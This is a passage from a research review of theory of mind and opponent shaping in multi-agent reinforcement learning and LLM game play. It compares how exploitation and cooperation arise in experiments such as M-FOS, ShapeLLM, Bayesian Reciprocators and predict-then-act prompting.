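Lu and colleagues' main table gives the better of two M-FOS results for each of three partners. In all three, M-FOS exploited its partner, earning more than a naive learner would in its place while the partner earned less. The naive learner scored −2.14, which is worse than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. But in two of the six pairings both players gained. When trained with the genetic algorithm, M-FOS still earned more than the naive learner but left it better off than another naive learner did. When trained with PPO, M-FOS came close to full cooperation with LOLA. The objective was the same in all six pairings,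 so with these two partners the training method alone changed whether the partner lost.

In the Coin Game, two PPO learners scored 4.25 each. When M-FOS replaced one of them, it scored 44.26 and the remaining PPO learner scored −24.62. M-FOS saw only past play, not its partner's parameters. The PPO learner had learned to collect more coins of its own colour, which spares the other player a penalty, and M-FOS profited from this restraint.

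These results show how much an agent can gain by influencing what a partner learns, but they are less direct evidence about theory-of-mind modules. M-FOS is model-free, so it has no separate component for predicting the partner that researchers could remove. Lu and colleagues can therefore only compare it with different learning algorithms.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether language models can shape each other in a similar way. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts the approach in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which merges the two levels of M-FOS into a single agent with a memory that lasts across games. ShapeLLM puts this memory into the prompt as the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome.

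Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and both were trained with reinforcement learning. They played five 20-round games in a row. The naive learner updated its parameters after every game, but the shaper updated only after all five, so its training rewarded it for changes in its partner's behaviour. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

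| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The clearest exploitation was in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, which here gave 4 points to a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The naive learner cooperated almost constantly with a shaper that almost always defected, although defecting would have earned the learner at least 1 point a round. Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied how often the naive learner cooperated before training. Learners that started at about 75% cooperation ended with 0.01 points a round, and those that started at about 25% ended with 0.07.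 Shapers reduced their cooperation faster against the more cooperative learners.

In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. A driver who swerves loses to one who goes straight, but both do very badly if neither swerves. Each pair of naive learners settled on one player swerving, and which one varied between runs, so each learner's payoff averaged 2. The shaper got the better role every time. Matching Pennies is zero-sum, so the shaper's gain there came from its partner.

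Play became more cooperative in the last two games. In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together each get a reward of 4. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so hare is the safer choice. About 90% of naive pairs settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The shaper had nothing to gain from misleading its partner, because its own reward was highest when both chose stag.

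In the final game, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its partner's rewards unchanged. The shaper then led its partner to cooperate and cooperated in return. Its score of 5.88 includes the bonus, and by the original payoffs both players earned a little under 3. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. This moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, so the partner would have exploited the shaper.

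An ablation tested whether extra information alone could explain the shaper's advantage. One naive learner received the outcome counts for the current game but still updated after every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players again earned 1. In Chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to benefit, earning 2.60 to its partner's 1.38, but it earned 1.00 to its partner's 3.00 when the researchers changed the labels for the partner's moves. The counts within a game are therefore not enough to explain the shaper's advantage. But the ablation removed both the memory across games and the longer training objective, so it does not show how much each contributed.

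### What language models write about their opponents

Training an agent on its partner's learning process is demanding, but language models can also reason about an opponent without further training. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) observed this in seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Models from Google, OpenAI and, in one tournament, Anthropic played against fixed strategies and each other. They wrote a short rationale before every move, 31,949 in all. After each of five phases, higher-scoring strategies had more copies in the next.

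Two language models then coded about a tenth of the rationales for whether they contained a hypothesis about the opponent. The table shows the cooperation rate with and without such a hypothesis for the rationales on which both models agreed, with the number of rationales in brackets.

| Models and chance of the game ending each round | With reasoning about the opponent | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 10% | 83% (198) | 94% (17) |
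| Gemini, 25% | 74% (57) | 100% (13) |
| Gemini, 75% | 2% (44) | 0% (103) |
| OpenAI, 10% | 86% (216) | 100% (27) |
| OpenAI, 25% | 96% (270) | 100% (44) |

In the longer games, both companies' models cooperated less when they reasoned about their opponent. Part of this was retaliation. After an opponent defected, the OpenAI models defected in return 76% of the time with this reasoning and never without it. For Gemini, the figures were 97% with it and 85% without. A drop in cooperation is therefore not enough to show exploitation, because it can also come from self-defence.

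The models differed more clearly in what they did after successfully defecting against a cooperating opponent. In the tournament with all three companies, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation 65% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 32% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 16%. Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini Machiavellian for its readiness to exploit cooperative opponents. In one game, Gemini detected that its opponent was alternating between cooperation and defection regardless of Gemini's moves, and chose to keep defecting. Against such an opponent, constant defection earns an average of 3 points a round, compared with 1.5 for constant cooperation, and cuts the opponent's average from 4 to 0.5.

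Another rationale shows how a mistaken model of a partner can protect that partner. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, Gemini guessed that its opponent would either always cooperate or play tit-for-tat, and it kept cooperating, citing the risk of retaliation. The opponent was actually playing win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Against constant defection, this strategy cooperates every other round. With a 25% chance of the game ending each round, Gemini could have expected about 13.1 further points from constant defection and 12 from cooperation, so a more accurate model would have given a selfish player a reason to defect. Constant defection would have cut the opponent's expected further points from 12 to 1.7.

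The most extreme defection came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated in only 2% of its moves when each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round. It grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, while GPT-4o mini, which cooperated 96% of the time in the same conditions, died out. Only 44 of the 147 rationales in the table for that tournament contain reasoning about the opponent, whereas nearly all the Gemini rationales coded there mention how soon the game might end. Gemini defected mainly because the game was likely to end soon, which it could have done without any theory of mind.

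Payne and Alloui-Cros observed this reasoning without adding or removing a module. They did not control when the models wrote about an opponent, and the situations that prompted this may also have affected the models' moves. On an opening move, for instance, there is no behaviour to interpret, and cooperation is common. The two coders also applied different standards, one requiring an explicit guess about strategy and the other accepting any mention of past moves as a reason. Each tournament ran only once, with models that their makers have since replaced.

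One competitor did have an explicit module, which used Bayes' rule to estimate which of four simple strategies its opponent was playing and chose the best reply to the most likely one. It grew from 2 copies to 7 in a tournament with a 10% chance of ending each round, but died out when the chance was 75%, which left it little time to learn. There was no version without the Bayesian update to compare it with, so we can't tell what the module contributed to its success.

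### When both players model each other

Supporters of the cooperation view can answer that exploitation depends on only one agent modelling the other, and should disappear once both do. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) summarises the M-FOS results as exploitation of naive learners and reciprocity between two shapers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two M-FOS agents earned −1.01 each and played something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they earned 20.56 each, nearly five times as much as two PPO learners.

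This cooperation depended partly on the training schedule. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents, because independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on where the agents start. When Meulemans and colleagues later trained agents with the M-FOS rule in mixed groups, the whole group learned to defect.

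Self-play is a poor test for exploitation, though, and the case against this view is weaker when different kinds of modeller meet. LOLA and M-MAML both take account of how their partner learns, yet M-FOS exploited both of them in at least one version, even though M-MAML had learned to start close to tit-for-tat. An agent that looks further ahead can still exploit a partner with some ability to model others.

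Mutual shaping can also hurt both players. In the version of Chicken that Lu and colleagues used, a collision costs each player 100 points. Two naive learners averaged about 0, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each went straight to make the other swerve. When M-FOS met LOLA, the result depended on who could commit first. When M-FOS had to start from a random policy, it scored −0.94 and LOLA scored 0.87, but when M-FOS could choose its starting policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5. Two M-FOS agents avoided large losses and averaged −0.01.

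Extortioners do badly against each other too. If both players enforce the extortion equation with χ above 1, each one's gain over mutual defection must be χ times the other's, so both gains must be zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that this limits how far extortion can spread, because extortioners meet each other more often as they become more common. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), zero-determinant strategies that forgive defectors came to dominate all but the smallest evolving populations. But *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that zero-determinant strategies could persist and keep exploiting other strategies if they could recognize each other.

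## The view that the agent's reward decides: theory of mind with and without prosocial rewards

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a shaper that exploited its partner in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperated when they raised its reward for mutual cooperation. On the reward view, the same is true of agents with theory-of-mind modules in general, because the module supplies predictions and the reward determines how the agent uses them.

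If the reward determines whether an agent cooperates or exploits, then changing the reward while keeping the module should change how the agent treats its partner. A prosocial reward should also produce some cooperation in an agent that has no module. Testing both predictions fully requires four versions of the same agent, with and without the module and with and without the prosocial reward.

### Adding the partner's payoff to the agent's own

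The simplest prosocial reward is the agent's own payoff plus w times its partner's. The agent is selfish when w is 0 and counts both payoffs equally when w is 1. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent's reward is as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 + w |
| Advantage of cooperating | 3w − 2 | 4w − 1 |

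If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected advantage of cooperating is

p(3w − 2) + (1 − p)(4w − 1) = 4w − 1 − p(w + 1)

so the agent cooperates when p is below (4w − 1)/(w + 1). This threshold is 0 when w = 1/4 and 1 when w = 2/3. The agent therefore always defects if w is below 1/4 and always cooperates if w is above 2/3. A prediction of the partner's move can change its choice only between those values.

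There, predicting what partners will do can make an agent with a prosocial reward exploit the cooperative ones. Suppose w is 1/2, which puts the threshold at 2/3, and that half of all partners cooperate with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Without a module, the agent expects any partner to cooperate half the time, which is below the threshold, so it cooperates with everyone. With a module that tells the two groups apart, it still cooperates with the likely defectors but defects against the likely cooperators. Against each likely cooperator, it earns an average of 1.9 points more by defecting than by cooperating, and the partner earns 3.1 fewer, which counts as exploitation under the payoff definition.

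This happens because an agent that cooperates gives up 2 points and adds 3 to its partner's score if the partner cooperates, but gives up only 1 and adds 4 if the partner defects. An altruist therefore helps its partner more, for each point it gives up, when the partner defects.

Reciprocity reverses the effect by making w depend on the partner's conduct. If the agent sets w equal to p, for example, it cares more about partners who are more likely to cooperate. The advantage of cooperating is then 3p − 1 − p², which is positive when p is above about 0.38. The agent therefore defects against likely defectors, but a surer prediction that its partner will cooperate now favours cooperation.

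### Caring about partners with the same values

The Bayesian Reciprocator, the agent that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use to defend the cooperation view, has a weight of this kind. It depends on what the agent infers about its partner's values:

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another player j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability the agent assigns to j also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. Bᵢⱼ starts at 0.5, and the agent divides the remaining probability equally among the other types it considers. In the basic version, these are a selfish player and an altruist who values everyone's payoff as much as its own.

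In the donor game described earlier, the giver loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3. A reciprocator therefore gives when 3B is above 1, or B is above 1/3, and it starts out generous. The table follows a reciprocator called Bob as he watches Alice decide whether to give to him. The percentages come from Bayes' rule with the 2.5% error rate from the main simulations.

| Bob's earlier move | Alice's move | Bob's belief that Alice is a reciprocator |
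|---|---|---|
| None | Gives | 66% |
| None | Keeps | 2% |
| Kept | Keeps | 66% |
| Kept | Gives | 2% |

If Bob refused first, Alice's refusal counts slightly in her favour, because a reciprocator would have retaliated and an altruist would not.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give each pair of players one shared set of beliefs, based on everything both have seen, to track what Alice believes about Bob without nesting models inside models. Bob assumes Alice believes what an outsider who saw the same events would believe. This saves computation, but it can go wrong when one player misperceives an action without knowing it.

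In the last row, Alice gives to Bob after he has refused her, so he concludes that she is probably an altruist. Because he cares only about other reciprocators, he then stops giving to her. He would have kept giving if he had never revised his starting belief of 0.5. Because of his inference, he keeps 1 point and she misses out on 3 each time he is the donor, which is exploitation by the payoff definition. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that their agent is a "parochial cooperator". In their simulations, it usually recognized selfish players within a few interactions but took longer to tell altruists from reciprocators, since both start by cooperating.

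They tested the agent in randomly generated games in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another, with amounts that change every time. Between generations, players tended to copy those who had earned more for themselves, so caring about others was favored only if it raised a player's own earnings. In populations of ten, selfish players were the most common type when each pair played fewer than three games, and reciprocators were when each pair played three or more. With nine games per pair, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors. They also outcompeted players who tried to keep payoffs equal.

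Reciprocators could succeed even when no pair met twice, as long as enough interactions were public. They coped with action errors above 20% in this setting, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponents included unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift and an extortioner with χ = 2. Reciprocators were the most common type in nearly all the settings tested. Unconditional defectors still won when games were very short, errors were very frequent or cooperation provided little more than the cooperator gave up. The other cooperative strategies collapsed once more than 10% of moves were errors, but reciprocators survived error rates two to three times as high because one bad move has little effect on a long record of good ones.

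These results support the cooperation view to the extent that an agent with theory of mind beat simpler strategies, including exploitative ones. But the reciprocator differs from its competitors in both its inferences and its values, and no competitor combined the same inferences with a selfish reward. In the randomly generated games, those inferences would not have helped a selfish player. Each player considers only its payoffs in the current game, where giving never increases the giver's payoff, so a selfish player would refuse every costly gift whatever it believed about the recipient.

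Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that players cannot fake being reciprocators without adopting the same behaviour. However, a selfish player that planned ahead could use the inferences by behaving like a reciprocator until the last game and then keeping everything. They did not test such a player, so the simulations don't show how well conditional care resists a selfish player that also has a theory-of-mind module.

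### Guilt about disappointing a partner

A module can also help determine the reward. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that lose reward when they believe they have let their partner down. The idea comes from psychological game theory, in which a player's payoff can depend on beliefs as well as moves.

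The agent keeps two beliefs: how likely its partner is to cooperate, and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues call these zero-order and first-order beliefs, though they are first and second order in the numbering used here. From both, the agent calculates φ, the payoff it thinks its partner expects. Its own reward is then

own payoff − θ × max(0, φ − partner's actual payoff)

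where θ is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. There is no penalty if the partner gets at least φ.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this reward would make the agent's choice depend on the partner's trust. Suppose the agent is sure that its partner will cooperate, and thinks the partner expects it to cooperate with probability x. Then φ is 3x, so defecting is worth 5 − 3θx and cooperating is worth 3. If θ is 1, the agent cooperates only when x is above 2/3. It would defect against a partner who cooperates but expects to be cheated. A better model of the partner's expectations could therefore make this agent either more or less cooperative.

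Nguyen and colleagues did not test that case. They used the Stag Hunt, in which a selfish player who is confident that the partner will hunt stag also wants to hunt stag. In their main version, two stag hunters get 40 each and two hare hunters get 20 each. If the players choose differently, the hare hunter gets 30 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

Guilt can make stag the better choice even for an agent that doubts its partner. If the agent puts both probabilities at one half, φ is 22.5. If it and its partner both hunt hare, the partner gets 20, which is 2.5 less than φ. With θ at 200, the value in this experiment, the guilt penalty is 500, so the agent's reward is 20 − 500, or −480. If the agent hunts stag alone, it gets 0 with no guilt penalty, because the partner's 30 is above φ. The agent now prefers stag whatever its partner does. Nguyen and colleagues prove that mutual stag hunting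 becomes the only equilibrium in definite actions once φ is above the payoff for mutual hare hunting and θ is large enough. At θ = 200, φ only has to exceed 20.1.

They first compared these agents with guilt-averse agents that never updated their belief about what the partner expected. After 500 steps, the agents with the full module cooperated more, especially if they started out unlikely to cooperate. In a separate tournament with random pairings, groups with the module but without guilt settled into cooperation much more slowly than groups with both. When the groups were larger, those without guilt also earned less over the last 100 of 5,000 rounds.

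The most informative experiment put two neural-network agents on a four-by-four grid, where they could catch a moving stag together or a hare alone. Selfish agents did not learn to hunt the stag, even when they started next to it. From that position, three kinds of agent with prosocial rewards learned about equally well: the full guilt-averse agents, guilt-averse agents with the fixed belief, and agents that disliked unequal payoffs. When they started near the hares, both guilt-averse kinds learned faster than the agents that disliked inequality, and the full agents learned fastest. In this game, the prosocial reward determined whether agents learned to cooperate at all, and the module mainly affected how fast they learned. This fits the reward view, though the experiment did not test agents with a module and a selfish reward.

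The module's task was also unusually easy. After every game, Nguyen and colleagues told the agents whether each player had followed a cooperative policy, and the agents knew their partners' payoffs. In a harder game with two agents and a dangerous beast, the researchers added the module and guilt to an existing learning method at the same time. The agents learned sooner to attack the beast together, but it is unclear from this comparison which addition helped.

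### Prosocial rewards without a module

The agents that disliked unequal payoffs in the grid experiment follow the design in Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. For an agent i among N players, the reward is

rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term penalizes the agent for earning less than others, and the β term penalizes it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. Their version of guilt needs no theory of mind, because it depends only on what the players earned, not on what they expected.

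In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the β term reduces the value of defecting against a cooperator to 5 − 5β, so cooperating is better if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, the agent still prefers to defect. With β at 0.6 and no envy, it cooperates when p is above one half. A confident prediction of cooperation therefore encourages this agent to cooperate, whereas it encouraged the agent with w = 1/2 to defect. Whether a module makes an agent more or less cooperative can thus depend on which prosocial reward the agent has.

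Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five reinforcement learners with no component for modelling one another. Players rarely earn rewards at the same moment in these games, so each agent compared smoothed records of everyone's recent rewards. Agents could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

In the first game, Cleanup, the supply of apples depends on someone cleaning, as it does in CleanUp-lite, the game described earlier that was modeled on it. Selfish learners did badly, but in groups where all five agents had the guilt term, two regularly cleaned and the group collected many more apples. Envy did not help, because fining a free-rider does not directly make cleaning more attractive.

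In the second game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return to an area that players have stripped bare. Guilt helped only slightly here, while envy helped much more. One envious agent out of five was enough to protect the apples, because it fined players who picked too many. The fines used up a large part of the group's reward.

Selfish actions in both games earn reward immediately but do harm later, which makes the harm hard to learn from. The prosocial terms penalize such actions, or lead to punishment for them, almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these extra rewards, the benefit disappeared. An agent that predicts how its partners will respond might solve the same problem by anticipating the harm, as the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues do. A theory-of-mind module and a prosocial reward can therefore sometimes substitute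 for each other, and adding a module to agents that already have the right reward may change little.

But a fixed guilt term leaves agents open to exploitation. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to be guilty agents. They say their method is easier to scale because it doesn't model other agents, but they also list as a weakness that it relies on past outcomes instead of predictions. Inference can help here, because it lets the Bayesian Reciprocator withdraw its care from partners who turn out to be selfish.

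### Rewarding accurate predictions of beliefs

A reward can also target the accuracy of the module. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward for predicting what other agents believed. Each agent's network has a layer that outputs its beliefs about the environment, such as which of two landmarks is the target. The agent also predicts the beliefs of every other agent, and its total reward is

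task reward − λ × (average error in predicting the others' beliefs)

where λ sets the importance of accurate prediction. Oguntola and colleagues call these predictions second-order beliefs, but they are first order by the numbering used here. The extra reward encourages an agent both to predict better and to seek out situations in which others' beliefs are easy to predict. It does not depend on anyone else's payoff, so it is not prosocial.

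The task combined teamwork with deception. A team of agents earned more by getting close to the target and keeping an adversary away from it. The adversary did not know which landmark was the target and had to work it out from the team's movements. The table shows average rewards per episode over five training runs. In all three conditions, every agent formed beliefs about the environment.

| Who got the extra reward for predicting beliefs | Team's reward | Adversary's reward |
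|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

The side with the extra reward did better, and the other side did worse. Team members sometimes swapped landmarks when their team had the extra reward, and the adversary moved to a landmark more decisively when it had the reward. The two sides had opposed goals, so calling this exploitation is not very informative. The same training objective helped the team mislead the adversary and helped the adversary find the target, as the reward view would predict.

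The evidence is preliminary. The team's gain of 0.55 and loss of 0.57 are not much larger than the reported spread of about 0.4, although the adversary's changes are clearer. The study also had no purely cooperative version of the task and no condition in which both sides had the extra reward.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

In fully cooperative tasks, every agent already benefits when its partner succeeds, so experiments on these tasks vary the theory-of-mind module but not the agents' motives. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, had people play a game with joint goals alongside planning agents that either did or did not infer their partners' intentions. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation*, gave teams of learning agents a single model that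 predicts what all members will observe. The teams did better than standard learners in navigation tasks and the video game StarCraft, but this result does not show how a selfish agent would behave with the same model.

The table classifies the main studies by whether their agents had a theory-of-mind module and whether the agents' reward was prosocial. Shared goals count as prosocial, and a dash marks a combination the experiment did not include.

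| Experiment | Neither | Module only | Prosocial reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | Naive learners | LOLA agents | – | – |
| Cross and colleagues | Agent without theory-of-mind prompts | Full agent | – | – |
| Oguntola and colleagues, towards the opposing side | No reward for predicting beliefs | Reward for predicting beliefs | – | – |
| Hughes and colleagues | Selfish learners | – | Inequity-averse learners | – |
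| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Selfish players | – | Altruists and inequality-averse players | Bayesian Reciprocators |
| Nguyen and colleagues, pairs | – | – | Guilt with a fixed belief | Guilt with updated beliefs |
| Nguyen and colleagues, groups | – | Module without guilt | – | Module with guilt |
| Nguyen and colleagues, grid | Selfish learners | – | Inequity aversion, or guilt with a fixed belief | Guilt with updated beliefs |
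| Lim and colleagues | – | – | Planner without theory of mind | Planner with theory of mind |
| Zhao and colleagues | – | – | Standard learners | Learners with the collective model |

Some entries fit only loosely. Nguyen and colleagues' agents with a fixed belief still predict their partner's move, so they have part of the module. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' player types differ in more than whether they have a module.

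Every combination appears somewhere in the table, but no experiment has all four. The two that come closest, the grid experiment and the evolutionary simulations, both lack the agent that the exploitation view is about, one with a module and a selfish reward. Nguyen and colleagues included such an agent in their groups, but had them play the Stag Hunt, where a selfish agent has no reason to defect against a partner it expects to cooperate. For language models, *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) combines theory-of-mind reasoning with greedy, fair or selfless instructions in the ultimatum game, though instructions are not the same as a trained reward.

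The missing experiment would train one kind of agent with and without a theory-of-mind module, and with and without a prosocial reward, on a game with a real temptation to defect. It would record the partner's payoff as well as the agent's. It would also need naive partners, because when partners retaliate, a selfish agent with a good module may cooperate just as much as a prosocial one, and the results would then fit both the reward view and the cooperation view.

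## Asking language models to predict a partner's move in repeated games

In predict-then-act prompting, researchers ask a language model to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. They can add or remove this step without retraining the model or changing the payoffs. By the earlier arithmetic, it should usually help both players in a coordination game. It should not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Kang's proof covers this prompt as a special case and shows that such agents both defect.

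### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

Akata and colleagues first tried asking for a prediction of the partner's move in 2023 to correct a failure they had found in OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes. It earned 10 points when both players chose its favourite option, 7 when both chose the partner's favourite, and nothing when they chose differently. The partner was a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round and so matched its partner only half the time. Changing the labels, the currency or the cover story made no difference.

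A player that believed its partner was choosing by coin toss would also insist, since insisting would earn it an average of 5 points a round and giving way only 3.5. But GPT-4 had picked up the partner's pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's moves, it did so correctly from round 5, and from round 3 when it watched the same game as an outsider. With predict-then-act prompting, it also began to alternate in round 5. The table shows the points that result from its choices.

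| | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the prompt | 5 of 10 | 50 | 35 |
| GPT-4 with the prompt | 8 of 10 | 71 | 65 |
| Perfect turn-taking | 10 of 10 | 85 | 85 |

Both players gained, so the prompt made GPT-4 more cooperative by the payoff definition. The partner gained more than GPT-4 did, and its share of the gain was even larger when it was stubborn. Against a program that always chose its own favourite, GPT-4 gave way in six rounds without the prompt and in nine with it. This raised GPT-4's score from 42 to 63 and the program's from 60 to 90. A selfish partner that knew GPT-4 would adapt could therefore score more by never giving way.

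The 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* also reports an experiment with 195 people. Each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in random order. Akata and colleagues told them they might face a person or a program, but all played GPT-4, with the prompt either in both games or in neither.

In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored higher against the prompted model and matched its choice more often. The evidence for the difference in scores was strong, with the data about 80 times more likely if the prompt had an effect than if it had none (a Bayes factor of 80.6). The researchers did not compare GPT-4's scores, but each matched round pays the two players 17 points between them, so the extra matches increased their combined total. People were also more likely to think the prompted model was a person.

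### Predictions that a model does not use

GPT-4 needed only a reminder to act on its predictions, but Riemer and colleagues found that several open models needed more. They paired each model with a partner that played the same move in all 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors. Meta's Llama-2 70B Chat predicted 92.1% of its partner's moves, yet it scored 0.857 points a round less than the best reply would have. Random play would have fallen short by 1 point, and rational replies to Llama's own predictions by only 0.119.

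They then put the prediction into the prompt, a method they call social prompting. The table shows the results for Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, against partners that always played the same move. The figures are points lost per round compared with the best reply.

| Game | Asked directly for a move | Given its own prediction first | Rational reply to the same predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 0.881 | 0.643 | 0.119 |
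| Battle of the Sexes | 2.518 | 2.082 | 0.182 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.365 | 1.098 | 0.110 |

Between 92% and 97% of these predictions were correct. Social prompting reduced the loss in all three games, but most of the avoidable loss remained in the first two games and more than a third of it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Riemer and colleagues also took Mixtral's move straight from its next-word probabilities, with no written prediction. Mixtral then lost 0.542, 2.055 and 0.949 points, slightly less than with social prompting in each game.

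Llama-3 70B, a later model, played poorly even when Riemer and colleagues told it exactly what its partner was about to play, so poor predictions were not the main problem. With that information, it lost 0.238 points a round in Rock, Paper, Scissors, 1.343 in the Battle of the Sexes and 0.839 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs or the partner lost 0.083, 0.211 and 0.086 in the same games. The researchers suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over a long prompt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3's loss fell below 0.25 when they left either the payoffs or the record of past rounds out of the prompt.

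### Prediction and defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Mixtral could reduce its loss against Riemer and colleagues' fixed-move partners only by defecting more often, which counts as exploitation when the partner always cooperates. In the Battle of the Sexes, a smaller loss generally meant that the players' choices matched more often, which helps both of them.

GPT-4 behaved similarly when Akata and colleagues told it its partner's moves in advance. In each round, mutual cooperation gave both players 8 points and mutual defection gave them 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. The partner was a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. Without the forecast, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected for the rest of the game, scoring 90 points to its partner's 10. With the forecast, it defected in all ten rounds,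 scoring 95 points to its partner's 5.

A different hint about the same partner had the opposite effect. When the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3. If it cooperated to the end, both players would have scored 74, which is 16 points less for GPT-4 and 64 more for its partner than if GPT-4 had kept defecting. The hint contained less information about the partner's next move than the full forecast did, but it gave GPT-4 a reason to forgive the first defection, and GPT-4 acted on it.

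Predictions are harder to use well against a partner that retaliates. Riemer and colleagues report that open models also had trouble adapting to partners that play in the style of tit-for-tat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, lost only 0.121 points a round against fixed-move partners. Against tit-for-tat, it predicted 88.9% of moves correctly but lost 4.789 points a round, while the simple learning program lost 0.248. Defecting every round is right against a partner whose move is fixed, but it loses points against one that copies the defection. In the Battle of the Sexes, the same model lost only 0.045 points a round against tit-for-tat.

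The experiment with people produced a weaker result in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Battle of the Sexes. Mutual cooperation became slightly more common when GPT-4 used the prompt, with a Bayes factor of 6.5. People's scores did not change, with a Bayes factor of 0.2, which means the data were about five times more likely if the prompt had no effect on scores. A person earns 3 more points when a round moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so either the extra cooperation was too rare to affect the scores, or people lost a similar amount in other rounds, perhaps because GPT-4 gave them fewer chances to defect unpunished. The change cannot be classified as cooperation or exploitation without GPT-4's own scores.

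Smaller models varied much more. In *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf tested six open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models played ten-round games against seven fixed strategies, including unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and three that chose at random. The three smallest models also played one another.

Their prompt asked for the model's own move before its prediction, so it was not strictly predict-then-act prompting. Any change in a model's play may therefore come from the mention of the opponent or from the new answer format, rather than from a written prediction. The table shows each model's cooperation rate and average points per round, first without this prompt and then with it. The partners' points can be calculated from how often each combination of moves occurred.

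| Model | Cooperation | Model's points | Partners' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3B | 90% → 0% | 2.08 → 2.23 | 3.32 → 0.69 |
| Llama 3B | 36% → 8% | 2.42 → 2.21 | 1.67 → 0.96 |
| Qwen 3B | 66% → 49% | 2.56 → 2.06 | 2.35 → 2.06 |
| Llama 8B | 58% → 54% | 2.46 → 2.54 | 2.15 → 2.04 |
| Qwen 7B | 69% → 74% | 2.40 → 1.96 | 2.57 → 2.97 |
| Falcon 7B | 51% → 57% | 2.52 → 2.50 | 1.98 → 2.14 |

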